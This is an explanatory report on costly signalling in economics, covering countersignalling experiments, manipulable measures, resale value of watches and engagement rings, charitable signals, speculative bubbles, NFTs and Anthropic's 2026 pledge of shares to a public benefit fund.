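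In one example, an employer interviews able, middling and weak job applicants. The able and middling applicants had good grades at school, and the weak ones did not. An applicant with good grades loses nothing by mentioning them, but lying about grades is risky. The interviewer will also hear from the applicants' former bosses, who recommend every able applicant, half of the middling ones and none of the weak ones. Weak, middling and able workers are worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer, and there are as many weak applicants as able ones.

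Suppose the interviewer believes that only middling applicants mention their grades. A middling applicant who mentions them gets 700. If he keeps quiet, the interviewer is equally likely to take him for able or weak, and he gets 650 on average, so he mentions them. An able applicant is sure of a good recommendation, so she gets 900 by keeping quiet and only 700 by mentioning her grades. Weak applicants also keep quiet if lying would cost them at least 300. Only middling applicants then mention their grades, as the interviewer believed.

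The recommendations do not have to be perfectly accurate. If a quarter of the able applicants get a bad one and a quarter of the weak applicants get a good one, an able applicant who keeps quiet still expects 712.5. But the applicant must be unsure what the interviewer has heard, because the ordinary model would apply again if both already knew what the boss had said.

Making a signal harder to send can lead the best senders to use it more. If good grades became so hard to get that middling students gave up on them, able students could no longer stand out by being modest and would have to earn the grades. Countersignalling can also lead an able student to avoid useful work she would have enjoyed, because doing it would make her look ordinary.

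Feltovich and colleagues tested the idea in 1995, mostly on undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. In each round, 16 players drew skill levels (four high, eight medium and four low), and each chose a good or a bad grade. Choosing a good grade lost low-skilled players 350 points and medium-skilled players 25, but gained high-skilled players 25. Each player then got a test result and a salary equal to the average productivity of everyone with the same grade and result. In half the sessions, the test was a coin toss. In the other half, high-skilled players always passed, medium-skilled players passed half the time and low-skilled players always failed.

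In the first three rounds, 98% of high-skilled players chose the good grade in both versions. In the last three rounds, usually of twelve, 95% still did so when the test was a coin toss, but only 56% did when it was informative. Players had evidently learned to give up a bonus because taking it made them look average. However, the theory predicts that no high-skilled players would choose the good grade with the informative test. It also predicts that medium-skilled players would keep choosing it in both versions, but they did so 75% of the time with the informative test and 95% with the coin toss. With the informative test, the difference between high- and medium-skilled players was not statistically significant at the usual level. The experiment supports the idea that people can learn to countersignal, though slowly and imperfectly.

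A receiver who treats silence as a sign of low quality may be wrong about senders who have other evidence of their quality. A sender with no track record lacks that evidence, so staying silent as the best senders do would only make him look weak.

### Senders work on the measure

Wealth is one of several hidden differences that can distort a signal. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider senders who differ in their *natural action* and their *gaming ability*. A sender's natural action is what he would do if he were not trying to impress anyone, and his gaming ability reflects how easily he can raise his action above that level. A receiver who wants to know the natural action sees only the action the sender takes, which depends on both.

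Frankel and Kartik (2020), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, use a simple version of the model in which

x = η + t·γ.

Here x is the observed action, η the natural action, γ gaming ability, and t the strength of the incentive to manipulate, which rises with the reward for a higher x and with the ease of changing it. One application is web search, where engines rank pages by features such as keywords, and site owners adjust those features to rank higher.

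Suppose site A has a natural relevance of 60 and an owner with little skill at such adjustments, so γ is 5. Site B has a natural relevance of 50 and a skilled owner, so γ is 25. If nothing depends on the ranking, t is 0 and the search engine measures 60 for site A and 50 for site B. At t = 0.5, both sites measure 62.5. At t = 1, site B leads by 75 to 65, although site A is still more relevant.

The damage comes from differences in owners' gaming ability. If every owner had the same ability, the search engine's designers could subtract the same amount from every site and recover the true order. If natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and independently, natural actions account for 1/(1 + t²) of the variation in what the receiver sees. That share is 80% when t is 0.5, 50% when t is 1, and 20% when t is 2. In the worked case with firms, by contrast, higher stakes made good firms spend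 more but left buyers just as well informed.

A signal can become less informative to the people who already use it when a new audience starts using it too. Borrowers can open or close accounts and adjust their balances to improve their credit scores. If landlords also start checking the scores, borrowers have more reason to do this, and lenders may learn less from them.

One remedy is to give the measure less weight than the data seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik show that a small cut in the weight reduces manipulation noticeably and makes decisions only slightly worse. But the lower weight is hard to keep to, because once senders have acted, the receiver would make better decisions by raising it. If senders expect that, they manipulate more from the start. A search company may be able to commit to a rule, but lenders who compete for the same borrowers probably cannot.

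Higher stakes do not always make a signal worse. *Stakes and Signals* compared similar students in Brazil who took the same standardised test for different purposes. For some, it only measured how well their schools were doing, so little depended on the result. For others, it was an admission exam that helped decide whether they got into a leading university. The gap in scores between rich and poor students was wider on the admission exam, which is consistent with richer families paying for preparation. Yet scores from that exam were more informative about how students would do at college, possibly because whatever leads students to prepare well also helps them at university. Frankel and Kartik's model allows for this, since a receiver who values skill at gaming a measure for its own sake has reason to reward the measure more. Whether gaming spoils a signal therefore depends on what the receiver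 wants to predict, though the wider gap remains a problem for anyone who wants the test to be fair.

### Receivers miss or discount the cost

All of these models assume that the receiver sees the signal and understands why a low-quality sender would not have sent it. Feltovich and colleagues built this assumption into their experiment by using a formula to set salaries, so the experiment could not show whether human employers would recognise modesty as confidence.

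Sometimes a costly signal fails because the receiver never looks at it. Galdin and Silbert used clients' clicks to estimate that clients considered about 12 of the 29 applications for the average job before ChatGPT, and about 17 of 63 afterwards. The site ranked applicants mostly by reputation and past performance, and not at all by their proposals, so a newcomer could spend an hour on a proposal that no client opened.

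Even a receiver who looks at a costly signal may not draw the intended conclusion. Scholars of international relations have long argued that a state can show its resolve by taking a costly step, such as mobilising troops, that a bluffing state would not take. In *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016), the political scientist Kai Quek reported an experiment in which senders used costly signals to convey resolve, but receivers did not infer resolve from them. Governments employ specialists to interpret one another's actions, which might narrow this gap, or might widen it if the specialists expect to be deceived.

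Inattention can stop good senders from signalling at all. In the case with two firms, suppose only 40% of buyers notice and understand the signal. Being believed is then worth 40 to a firm instead of 100. If the attentive buyers still expect 50 units, a good firm would pay 50 to gain 40, so it sends no signal and the attentive buyers lose the information too. A signal of 20 to 40 units would still separate the firms, but only if all the attentive buyers came to expect less.

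### Costly rules in nineteenth-century communes

The same kind of sacrifice can also be associated with very different results in different groups. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, a 2003 study by Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler, used historical records of 83 communes in the nineteenth-century United States. A commune shares what its members produce, so someone who does little work eats as well as everyone else. Strict rules might keep such people out, because giving up meat, private property or contact with outsiders is worthwhile for someone who means to stay and contribute, but much less so for someone looking for free meals.

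Sosis and Bressler compared the number of costly requirements each commune placed on its members with how long the commune lasted. Religious communes with more requirements survived longer, but the number of requirements did not predict survival among secular communes. If the requirements worked only by deterring uncommitted people, they should have helped both kinds of commune.

Sosis and Bressler suggested that the difference lies in how members regard the rules. A believer cannot easily test the claim that God forbids coffee, and keeping the rule may strengthen his faith. A member of a secular commune can ask what the rule is for, and may resent it if the answer is unconvincing.

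Other explanations don't involve signalling. Intense faith might lead a group both to adopt strict rules and to stay together, even if the rules did nothing. Members who have given up their property and outside friends also have less to go back to, which would keep them in the commune whatever the others inferred from the sacrifice. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a commune that lasts for decades has more time to add rules and leave records of them. Each explanation must still account for why the pattern is missing in secular communes. Faith does so most easily, because those communes had no shared religion to produce both strict rules and long survival.

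## What a signal costs when it can be resold

The café owner who pays for a launch campaign cannot get the money back. People also try to impress others with things they can sell later, such as watches and cars, and the price then overstates what they gave up. The *resale value* of such a signal, which economists also call its salvage value, is what the sender can get back by selling it or putting it to another use. The *net cost* is the price plus upkeep, less the present value of what the sender expects to recover:

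N = P + U − R/(1 + r)^T.

P is the price, U is the present value of upkeep such as insurance and repairs, and R is what the sender expects to sell the asset for after T years. The annual rate r is either the interest he pays on a loan or the return he gives up on his savings. The formula gives the cost he expects when he buys, since second-hand prices may change before he sells.

### One watch, two buyers

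Suppose a watch costs $10,000, needs no upkeep, and sells for $9,000 two years later. One buyer pays with savings that would have earned 5% a year. To him, the $9,000 is worth about $8,160 today (9,000/1.05²), so the watch costs him about $1,840. Another buyer borrows the money at 20% a year. To her, the $9,000 is worth $6,250 today (9,000/1.2²), so the same watch costs her $3,750.

Someone who recognises the watch may think its owner sacrificed $10,000, but the first buyer gave up less than a fifth of that. Resale has also made the cost unequal between the two buyers. Both lose $1,000 on the price, and the rest of the cost comes from having money tied up, which is much more expensive for the borrower. The relative gap between their costs widens as the watch keeps more of its price.

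| Resale price after two years | Net cost at 5% | Net cost at 20% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 | 1.0 |
| $5,000 | $5,460 | $6,530 | 1.2 |
| $9,000 | $1,840 | $3,750 | 2.0 |
| $10,000 | $930 | $3,060 | 3.3 |

A ratio of 2 was enough to separate good firms from bad in the worked case, so the watch can still separate people, but by their access to capital, which may not be what the receiver wants to know.

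Suppose a consultant's clients take an expensive watch as a sign that he is good at his job. Being thought good is worth $3,000 to a good consultant and $2,000 to a bad one, because a good consultant's clients come back. At an interest rate of 5%, the watch costs $1,840 after resale, so both good and bad consultants buy it. At 20%, it costs $3,750 and neither kind does. Clients can therefore tell who pays low interest, but they learn nothing about competence unless good consultants also tend to be richer. A $2,500 watch with no resale value would be a better signal, because only good consultants would find it worth buying, whatever interest rate they paid.

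The features that make a luxury good easy to recognise, and so more likely to impress strangers, may also make it cheaper to own, because the owner can resell it for more. *Understanding Second-hand Luxury Consumers* examined listings of women's bags on a leading luxury resale platform. It treats a typical design as making the brand more prominent, as a conspicuous logo does, and finds that bags with typical designs have a higher resale value.

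The formula also applies to a firm's machinery, and to an AI developer's compute if the developer can use it for something else. In each case, the receiver needs to know how much the sender could get back.

### Gifts that are hard to cash in

The receiver of a gift ends up owning the signal, so its resale value to her matters as well as its resale value to the giver. Camerer (1988), in *Gifts as Economic Signals and Social Symbols*, addresses an old puzzle in economics about why people find it crass to give cash, or exactly what the recipient asked for, when such gifts waste the least money. In Camerer's model, a gift signals how much the giver intends to invest in the relationship, and an inefficient gift can be a better signal.

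One reason to give an inefficient gift is that some people would accept an efficient one even if they had no interest in the giver. *Costly but worthless gifts facilitate courtship* (Sozou and Seymour, 2005) models this as a game between a male and a female. He offers a gift, and she decides whether to accept it and then whether to mate with him. In the version based on human courtship, he then stays or deserts. *Love's a gamble* (Freiberger, 2005) describes the payoffs. The male always gains from mating, but he gains more by staying if he finds her attractive and more by deserting if he does not. The female gains only from an attractive male who stays. Neither knows for certain whether the other finds them attractive.

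A cheap gift from a male would give a female little evidence that he means to stay. A valuable one could give her more, but a female with no intention of mating with him, whom Sozou and Seymour call a "gold-digger", would take it too. They found that the stable outcomes rely mostly on a gift that is costly to him but worthless in itself to her. The mathematics is the same in a second version of their model, in which the male never helps to raise the young and the female is unsure of his quality instead of his intentions.

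ScienceBlog's *Extravagant but worthless gifts help a guy get the girl* (2005) gives dinners and theatre trips as Sozou's examples. The man pays nothing if the woman declines the invitation, and she is likely to decline if she would not enjoy his company.

Besides saving a suitor money, a gift that uninterested women decline can show that he is serious, as an invented example illustrates. Suppose a successful courtship is worth $500 to a serious suitor and $200 to a casual one. The serious suitor is shy and interests 30% of the women he approaches, while the casual one is charming and interests 80%. If the gift is a bracelet, every woman accepts it, and the uninterested ones sell it. The serious suitor will then pay at most $150 for a bracelet (30% of $500), and the casual one will pay up to $160 (80% of $200), so the casual suitor will match any bracelet the serious one is willing to give.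 If the gift is a $300 dinner, uninterested women decline, so each man pays only when the woman is interested. The serious suitor gains $200 from each successful dinner, while the casual one would lose $100, however charming he is.

For this to work, the giver must be unable to recover the gift. Freiberger mentions that some male hanging flies try to steal theirs back after mating and use it on another female. The recipient must be able to see that the gift was expensive. She must also place little value on it apart from the giver, so dinner at a good restaurant doesn't qualify if she would enjoy it in anyone's company. Sozou and Seymour also model a single encounter, in which neither person has a reputation and each either finds the other attractive or doesn't.

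A gift that is worthless to the recipient is still a poor signal if it takes the giver little effort. Male dance flies usually bring females prey to eat, but some bring dried insects or bits of plant that are almost inedible. *Mating and Sexual Selection in Empidine Dance Flies (Empididae)* describes an experiment in which LeBas and Hockham replaced the males' gifts with others. Mating lasted longest when the gift was large and fresh, but a dry token worked about as well as a small fresh gift. The token may therefore be a way for males to cheat. In human courtship, a gold-digger might value a bad poem as little as a theatre trip, but the poem would not deter a casual suitor who could write it in five minutes.

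### Engagement rings

A diamond engagement ring looks more like the bracelet than the dinner, since the recipient could sell it. But it is harder to sell than the watch, and the diamond industry worked to keep it that way. Brinig (1990), in *Rings and Promises*, reports that De Beers, which controlled the supply of diamonds to the United States, designed its advertising partly to convince people that diamonds could not be resold. De Beers also threatened to cut off dealers who bought stones back from customers. It had its own reasons to discourage resale, because old diamonds compete with new ones. In Brinig's data, diamond prices were lower when Americans already owned more diamonds.

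Whoever sells the ring bears the resale loss. A couple who marry and keep the ring never incur it, but a suitor who never meant to marry has to take it into account. He loses the whole price if his partner keeps the ring when the engagement ends, and only part of it if he gets the ring back and sells it.

Brinig argued that Americans took up diamond rings as a replacement for a lawsuit. In the early twentieth century, a woman in almost every state could sue a man who broke off their engagement. She could recover her expenses, plus damages for humiliation and lost chances of marrying someone else. The damages were much larger if the couple had slept together, because many men would not marry a woman known not to be a virgin. Nearly half of engaged couples reportedly slept together between the wars. Critics came to see these suits as legalised blackmail. Indiana abolished them in 1935, and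 by 1945 sixteen states had done so.

Once breach-of-promise suits were gone, an engaged woman had much less protection if her fiancé left. An expensive ring restored some of it, provided she could keep the ring if he broke the engagement. In *Diamonds, Advertising, DeBeers and Sex*, Friedman compares the ring to a performance bond, the money a contractor puts up and loses if he fails to do the work.

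Brinig pointed out that diamond imports began to rise around 1935, when the first large group of states abolished the suits. The popularity of diamond rings is usually attributed to advertising, particularly the De Beers campaign with the slogan "a diamond is forever", but that national campaign did not start until 1939. Brinig estimated how much several factors contributed to demand between 1935 and 1960. The share of Americans living in states without the suits had the strongest association with diamond imports. A 10% rise in that share went with roughly 3% more imports. The number of people of marriageable age also mattered, and the Second World War reduced demand. Neither price nor the advertising campaign had a statistically significant effect.

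The timing is suggestive, but the regression is weaker evidence than it looks. Jewellers had not kept records of ring sales, so Brinig used national imports of gem-quality diamonds, with one figure per year and some years missing. Most diamond cutters moved from Europe to New York around the start of the war, so she counted cut stones before 1939 and uncut stones afterwards. The measure therefore changed just as the advertising began, which makes it hard to tell what effect the advertising had. She had no figures for spending on the campaign, so she could record only whether there was one. She included income in her equation for the price of diamonds but not in the one for demand, although Americans were recovering from the Depression in those years and could afford more jewellery.

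A better test would compare ring sales in states that abolished the suits early with sales in states that kept them, but Brinig could not run it because the industry had no records by state. The abolishing states were also unusual, with 47.7% of the population in 1935 but 67% of the marriages. Brinig took this as a sign that the threat of a lawsuit had pushed people into marrying. However, several of these states were known for granting divorces to visitors, who might have remarried there.

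Later trends fit Brinig's account fairly well. By 1965, 80% of brides chose a diamond engagement ring. Over the next fifteen years, incomes rose but demand for the rings levelled off and then fell, as sex outside marriage became more acceptable and a broken engagement did less damage to a woman's prospects. She acknowledged that people were also marrying later and less often, and either trend would reduce demand even if nobody had thought of the rings as bonds.

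### Who keeps the ring

If the ring is a bond, a man who breaks off the engagement should lose it, and that was the traditional rule. An English court held in 1917 that whoever breaks the contract to marry must give up the ring, and Brinig cites similar American cases. Justia Verdict's *When Love Yielded to Litigation* (2016) considers a related reading, in which the man has bought an option to marry and does not get his money back if he decides not to use it. But under ordinary contract law, the option would be enforceable only if the woman gave something in exchange.

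In 2016, by contrast, the Supreme Court of Virginia held that an engagement ring is a conditional gift, which the giver is entitled to get back if the marriage is called off, according to Harvard Law School. The court also held that the state's ban on suits for breach of promise does not prevent the giver from suing for the ring.

If a rule returns the ring to the man no matter who ends the engagement, what he loses by deceiving a woman is mostly the drop in resale value. Suppose a man with no intention of marrying buys a $6,000 ring that would resell for $2,000. If the woman keeps the ring when he leaves, he loses $6,000. If he gets it back and sells it, he loses $4,000. If rings held their value as well as the watch, he would recover $5,400 and lose only $600, apart from interest. De Beers therefore made the ring a more credible signal under this rule by making it hard to resell.

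The resale loss is evidence of what a man intended when he bought the ring, but it gives him no reason to go through with the wedding. If he bought it sincerely and then changed his mind, he has already lost the $4,000, and he can get $2,000 back by leaving and selling the ring. If the woman could keep the ring, he would lose it by leaving, but she could still sell it for only $2,000. A low resale value therefore makes the ring better at deterring insincere suitors but reduces the compensation for a woman whose fiancé leaves.

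Ordinary presents can cost a suitor more than the ring if he gets the ring back. Tushnet's *Rules of Engagement* describes how the millionaire John Lattanzio sued the model Ines Misan in 1997 for the return of gifts worth half a million dollars. They settled, and she returned a ring worth $290,000 but kept other gifts worth $210,000. Tushnet thought a court would probably have divided the gifts the same way. A recipient who expects that outcome should put less weight on the ring's price and more on the presents the giver can't reclaim.

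### Expensive weddings and divorce

*'A Diamond is Forever' and Other Fairy Tales* (Francis-Tan and Mialon, 2014) reports a survey of over 3,000 people in the United States who were or had been married. Those who had spent more on the ring and the wedding tended to have shorter marriages, after adjusting for a number of demographic and relationship characteristics. If expensive rings were reliable signals of commitment, one might expect those marriages to last longer.

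This counts against the jewellers' suggestion that a bigger diamond goes with a more lasting marriage, but does not show that rings fail as signals. The Marginal Revolution post *Wedding ring and ceremony expenditures predict shorter marriage duration* (2014) raises the question of whether marriages that need a costly signal are more fragile to begin with. Couples who already trust each other may not bother with an expensive ring, much as the able applicants in the countersignalling example did not mention their grades.

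An invented example of 100 couples shows how this could reverse the pattern. Eighty have no doubts about each other, buy cheap rings, and have a 90% chance of staying together. In the other twenty, one partner has doubts. Ten of these couples buy an expensive ring and have a 75% chance of staying together, while the ten who buy a cheap one have a 50% chance. An expensive ring should therefore reassure a partner with doubts. Yet a survey would find that 75% of marriages with expensive rings lasted, compared with about 86% of those with cheap rings.

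Spending could also shorten a marriage directly, since a couple who borrow for the wedding start married life in debt and might then argue about money. A correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations, even with controls, because a survey is unlikely to capture how sure two people were of each other years earlier. The result also concerns how long marriages last, whereas a ring is at most evidence of what the giver intended when he proposed, and he could have been sincere but wrong about how the marriage would go.

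### Giving the money to someone who needs it

The money spent on these signals could have done some good elsewhere. *Less costly signaling* (Christiano, 2016), a blog essay, gives the example of a Rolex, whose elaborate mechanism adds little to its looks or its usefulness as a watch but shows that the owner could afford it. Christiano writes that he would not be at all surprised to learn that signalling wastes a tenth of society's productive capacity. This guess is hard to check because most houses, clothes and cars are partly useful and partly for show.

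Christiano suggested that people keep the expense of signalling but change where the money goes. Friends and neighbours could admire conspicuous giving instead of conspicuous consumption. Governments could tax goods that people buy mainly for status. Someone with a good opportunity to be seen helping a friend for half an hour could instead offer a credit for half an hour of help, which the friend could use when it was worth most. A couple getting engaged could choose a cheap synthetic diamond and give 90% of the price of a natural one to charity.

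The charitable ring has an advantage over the bracelet because it can benefit somebody without attracting people who only want the gift. The money goes to a third party, so it is worth nothing to a gold-digger. The credit for half an hour of help lacks this advantage because someone who only wanted help would accept it.

A commenter on the essay objected that the ring would lose most of its value as a signal if the buyer already gave to charity. Suppose he plans to donate $10,000 this year and buys a $5,000 ring, of which $4,500 goes to a charity he would have supported anyway. He can cut his other donations by $4,500, and the ring has cost him $500. If s is the share of the price that goes to charity, and d is the fraction of that money he would have donated anyway, his net cost is

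N = P(1 − s·d).

The donation he no longer needs to make reduces what the ring costs him, just as resale value would. If he had never planned to give anything, d is 0 and he bears the full $5,000, so the ring costs the most for people who care least about charity.

On eBay, this difference in cost made donations informative because buyers were looking for sellers who enjoyed giving. A fiancée, however, wants to know how devoted her partner is to her. Another commenter made the same point about watches. He could afford a $4,000 watch and would buy one if the price included saving a life, but he would not buy a Rolex at that price. People would therefore learn about his generosity from the life-saving watch, but little about his wealth.

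Christiano agreed that the signal works only for people who do not greatly value the good it pays for. He argued, however, that people who overspend on signals evidently give little weight to those they outshine. One person's larger diamond makes everyone else's look smaller, and a buyer who cared enough about those other people would spend less. If the money went to them, the overspender would get little satisfaction from their gain and would still feel nearly the whole price as a sacrifice. With an ordinary charity, the buyer may care more about the people it helps than about the people he outshines. Christiano admitted that this would often happen and that he did not know how to match the two groups more closely.

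Christiano also considered raising the price. Suppose the committed donor thinks the ring's charity does only 80% as much good per dollar as his own favourite. The donor then cuts his other giving by $3,600 instead of $4,500, so a $5,000 ring costs him $1,400. For him to give up $5,000, the ring would have to cost about $17,900. But a buyer with no interest in charity would give up the whole $17,900. Christiano saw that the purchase would then mostly show that the buyer likes charity.

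Most people who see a ring do not make this calculation. A bride's parents may mainly want their son-in-law not to look cheap in front of their friends, and a real-looking diamond does that regardless of where the money went. The charitable ring is therefore easier to adopt, but only because the audience misjudges its cost, and the observers who best understand the donation have the most reason to discount it as a signal.

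Other commenters worried that donors would end up competing to look good rather than to do good. If donors get credit for how generous a gift appears, charities whose work looks good in photographs will do better than more effective ones. This danger is smaller when donors simply give money to an organisation whose results people can check, and larger for foreign aid projects, which can do harm if donors choose them badly.

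A tax avoids some of these problems. Hardly anyone voluntarily sends the government extra money, so the buyer of a heavily taxed ring has no planned donation to cut, and d is close to 0 even for a generous man. The ring would cost him nearly its full price, and the public would get the revenue. But the tax would have to cover every ring that looks expensive, because a synthetic diamond looks the same as a natural one to the naked eye. If synthetic stones were untaxed, a casual suitor could make the same impression for much less.

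## How market sentiment changes the price of a signal

The buyer who paid $10,000 for a watch expected to sell it for $9,000 two years later. That expectation depends on what he thinks other people will pay, which may depend on what they expect to resell it for. *Market sentiment* is buyers' optimism or pessimism about future prices, beyond what use or income from the asset justifies. It can change what a signal costs its owner even when the purchase price stays the same.

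### Three parts of the price

People buy a status good to use it, to be seen with it, and to sell it later. The most a buyer will pay is the sum of the three:

maximum price = E + D + R/(1 + r)^T.

E is the value of using the good while owning it, D is the value of being seen with it, and the last term is the present value of the expected resale price, as in the net-cost formula.

Suppose the buyer earns 5% on his savings, two years' use of the watch is worth $300 to him, and being seen with it is worth $1,540. The $9,000 he expects from reselling it after two years is worth about $8,160 today, so he will pay at most $10,000. Resale accounts for more than four fifths of that. If he could never sell the watch, he would pay at most $1,840.

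Part of a watch's resale price reflects the next owner's wish to wear it. Sentiment is the part that reflects only the hope that a later buyer will pay more. It is hard to measure because a watch or a painting produces no income that a buyer could compare with its price.

### Selling to a more optimistic buyer

An asset can sell for more than anyone thinks it is worth to keep. José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong explained how in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003). In their model, two groups of investors each trust a different source of news too much, so they disagree about the asset's value, and which group is more optimistic changes over time. Buyers pay extra for the chance to sell to the other group when it becomes the more optimistic one.

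In a simplified example, both groups value a painting at $100,000 today. Next year, each group's estimate will be either $120,000 or $80,000, with equal chances and independently of the other's. A buyer who plans to keep the painting expects it to be worth $100,000. But there is a one-in-four chance that her group's estimate falls to $80,000 while the other group's rises to $120,000, and she can then sell the painting for $40,000 more than she thinks it is worth. The chance to resell is worth $10,000 today, so she will pay $110,000, ignoring interest. If estimates could move by $40,000 in either direction instead of $20,000, she would pay $120,000.

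The premium comes from disagreement, so it can arise even when people aren't too optimistic on average, as long as pessimists can't easily bet against the asset. Pessimists about a company can sometimes borrow its shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. This selling pushes the price down, but nobody can do it with a particular painting.

High trading costs do not eliminate the premium either. If selling the painting cost $20,000, the owner would still gain $20,000 in the one case where she sells, so the chance to sell would be worth $5,000. Scheinkman and Xiong similarly found that a small trading cost reduces trading much more than it reduces the bubble.

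### The watch in a rising market

Suppose watch prices have been rising, and buyers expect to resell the $10,000 watch for $12,000 in two years. Discounted at 5% a year, that resale value is about $10,880 today, so the net cost is about minus $880. The maker may still sell the watch at the old list price and keep a waiting list. Observers still see a $10,000 watch, even though its owner expects to sacrifice nothing by buying it.

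People with no interest in watches will then buy one for the profit, and clients can't distinguish them from the people the watch was meant to identify. Someone who borrows at 20% still expects to pay about $1,670, but even a bad consultant gains $2,000 from being thought good. Both kinds of consultant now buy the watch at either interest rate, so clients can no longer even use it to tell who can borrow at the low rate.

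Sentiment can also spoil a signal that used to work. Suppose only good consultants bought the $2,500 watch when it had no resale value, but then collectors take an interest in it and owners come to expect $1,000 for it after two years. Discounted at 5%, that resale price lowers the net cost to about $1,590, and bad consultants buy the watch too. They would buy it at any expected resale price above about $550.

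When a signal becomes cheaper to send, receivers can often make it informative again by asking for more of it. That does not work if senders expect to profit from it, because someone who expects to gain $880 on one watch expects to gain $1,760 on two. The purchase then mainly shows that the buyer has capital and thinks prices will rise.

### After a crash

Suppose the price falls instead, and the owner gets only $6,000 for the watch after two years. He expected to gain $880 but has lost about $4,560 in present value. He never chose to make such a large sacrifice, though an observer might now credit him with one. The loss he expected when he bought the watch is evidence about his type, while the rest is evidence that he forecast badly or was unlucky.

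The crash can make the watch a better signal for people who buy it afterwards. Suppose a new buyer pays $6,000 and expects the price to keep falling, to $4,000 in two years. If he discounts the resale price at 5% a year, his net cost is about $2,370, which a good consultant will pay and a bad one will not. Buying the watch now separates the two kinds of consultant, which it did not do at $10,000.

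Clients still can't tell the new buyer from a speculator who bought during the boom and is waiting for prices to recover. If they judge watches by price, they may also be less impressed by one that costs $6,000. That lowers the value of being seen with it and could push its price down further.

### Art and watches

Benjamin Mandel's *Art as an Investment and Conspicuous Consumption Good* (2009) starts from the puzzle that art has earned less than shares on average, even though its price is volatile. In his model, owners accept a lower financial return because they enjoy displaying valuable art. For example, if shares of similar risk earn 6% a year and a $1 million painting is expected to gain 4%, the owner gives up $20,000 a year to display it. That $20,000 a year is a better measure of the signal's cost than the $1 million price. Mandel's argument is theoretical, so it shows only that display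 could explain the low returns.

In *Speculative Trading and Bubbles*, Julien Pénasse and Luc Renneboog use auction records to look for the speculative part of art prices. They report that prices and the number of sales tend to rise together, most strongly in the most volatile parts of the market, and that heavy trading predicts low returns in later years. Scheinkman and Xiong's model predicts this pattern, since disagreement raises both trading and prices. Owners may also prefer to sell when prices are high, which would explain why prices and sales rise together but not why low returns follow.

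The market for second-hand watches went through a similar boom. Prices of sought-after models climbed during 2021, and by early 2022 some steel Rolexes were selling for more than twice their list price. Prices then fell for most of the next two years. At the peak, anyone who could buy one of these watches at list price could immediately resell it at a profit. But it was hard to persuade a dealer to sell one, and dealers often favoured regular customers. A new owner's watch might therefore have been better evidence of his earlier spending at the shop than of any sacrifice in buying it.

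### NFTs

A non-fungible token, or NFT, is an entry in a public digital ledger that records who owns a particular item, often an image. Many owners use the image as their profile picture on social networks. Because the ledger also records sales and prices, NFTs provide unusually detailed data on status goods.

Lundy, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *NFTs as a Data-Rich Test Bed*, used these data to study the *bandwagon effect*, in which people want a good more when others have it, and the *snob effect*, in which they want it more when it is rare. The researchers proposed that the bandwagon effect makes people want to join a popular collection and the snob effect makes them want a rare item within it. Their data cover 48.6 million NFTs in 10,963 collections, held in about 3.8 million "wallets", or accounts, in January 2024.

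To test for the bandwagon effect, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the lowest asking price in each collection from a map of which wallets held which collections. When the network also had information about the images, its error was 23% smaller than the error from always guessing the median. They then added 100 imaginary owners to a collection, choosing rich wallets whose holdings overlapped with those of many other owners, and the network predicted a higher price 99.86% of the time. They also found that rarer items within a collection sold for more, which is consistent with the snob effect.

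The first result concerns the network's predictions, since nobody observed what happened to prices when these owners joined. Part of it may also come from how the researchers measured wealth. They added up the lowest asking prices of the collections in each wallet, so owners of expensive collections count as rich whether or not rich owners make a collection expensive.

The data do not cleanly separate buying NFTs for display from buying them to speculate. Lundy and colleagues, one of whom is also affiliated with the investment firm a16z crypto, argue that treating NFTs only as investments cannot explain why creators give some away to prominent people to generate hype. But hype also raises the price at which other owners can sell. The recipient of a free NFT has given up nothing to get it, even if similar ones sell at high prices. The public ledger lets an observer check what an owner paid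 and when, which is rarely possible with a watch, but it does not record the price at which the owner expected to sell.

### Anthropic's pledged shares

Company shares are not usually status goods, but the headline value of a promise to give some away also depends on other buyers' expectations. In *Investing in the public benefit* (18 October 2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund could give to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers affected by AI. Anthropic presented the fund as a new way to pursue its mission. This report interprets it as a costly signal, and the estimates of its cost to shareholders are inferred from the published terms.

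Stockholder approval was still pending when the Associated Press covered the announcement (carried by Boston 25 News). It appears to have been given since, because *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing for its share offering shows 846.8 million shares contributed to the fund. That was 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June, which counts stock options and similar rights as if they were already shares. Stockholder approval may not be much of an independent check in future, because an early version of the filing gave the seven co-founders control of 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

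Anthropic and its co-founders sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the IPO, and chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of stock privately (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Trading began on 19 November. The share price fell to $81.91 on 24 November (Ali, 2026, *ANT Falls Below Its $83 IPO Price in Its Fourth Session*), then closed at a record $121.04 on 3 December, according to the German report *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The table shows what the fund's 846.8 million shares were worth at each price.

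| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of the fund's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $70.3 billion |
| 19 November, opening price | $111.50 | $94.4 billion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $82.3 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $69.4 billion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $102.5 billion |

In the nine days to 3 December, the same shares gained $33 billion in value. Estimates had moved just as much before the offering. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective investors valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and at $1.2 to $1.3 trillion after technology stocks fell on 5 November. A 5% stake therefore fell from up to $100 billion to $60 to $65 billion in about a month.

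Existing shareholders give up a fraction of the company, and that fraction stays the same when the price moves. Suppose a company is worth $100 and has 100 shares, with five held by a fund the company owns and 95 by shareholders. As long as the fund keeps its five, the shareholders own the whole $100, because they own the company and the company owns the fund. If the fund gives the five away, the shareholders' 95 shares are worth $95, so they have lost 5%. If the company were worth $200, they would lose $10, which is still 5%.

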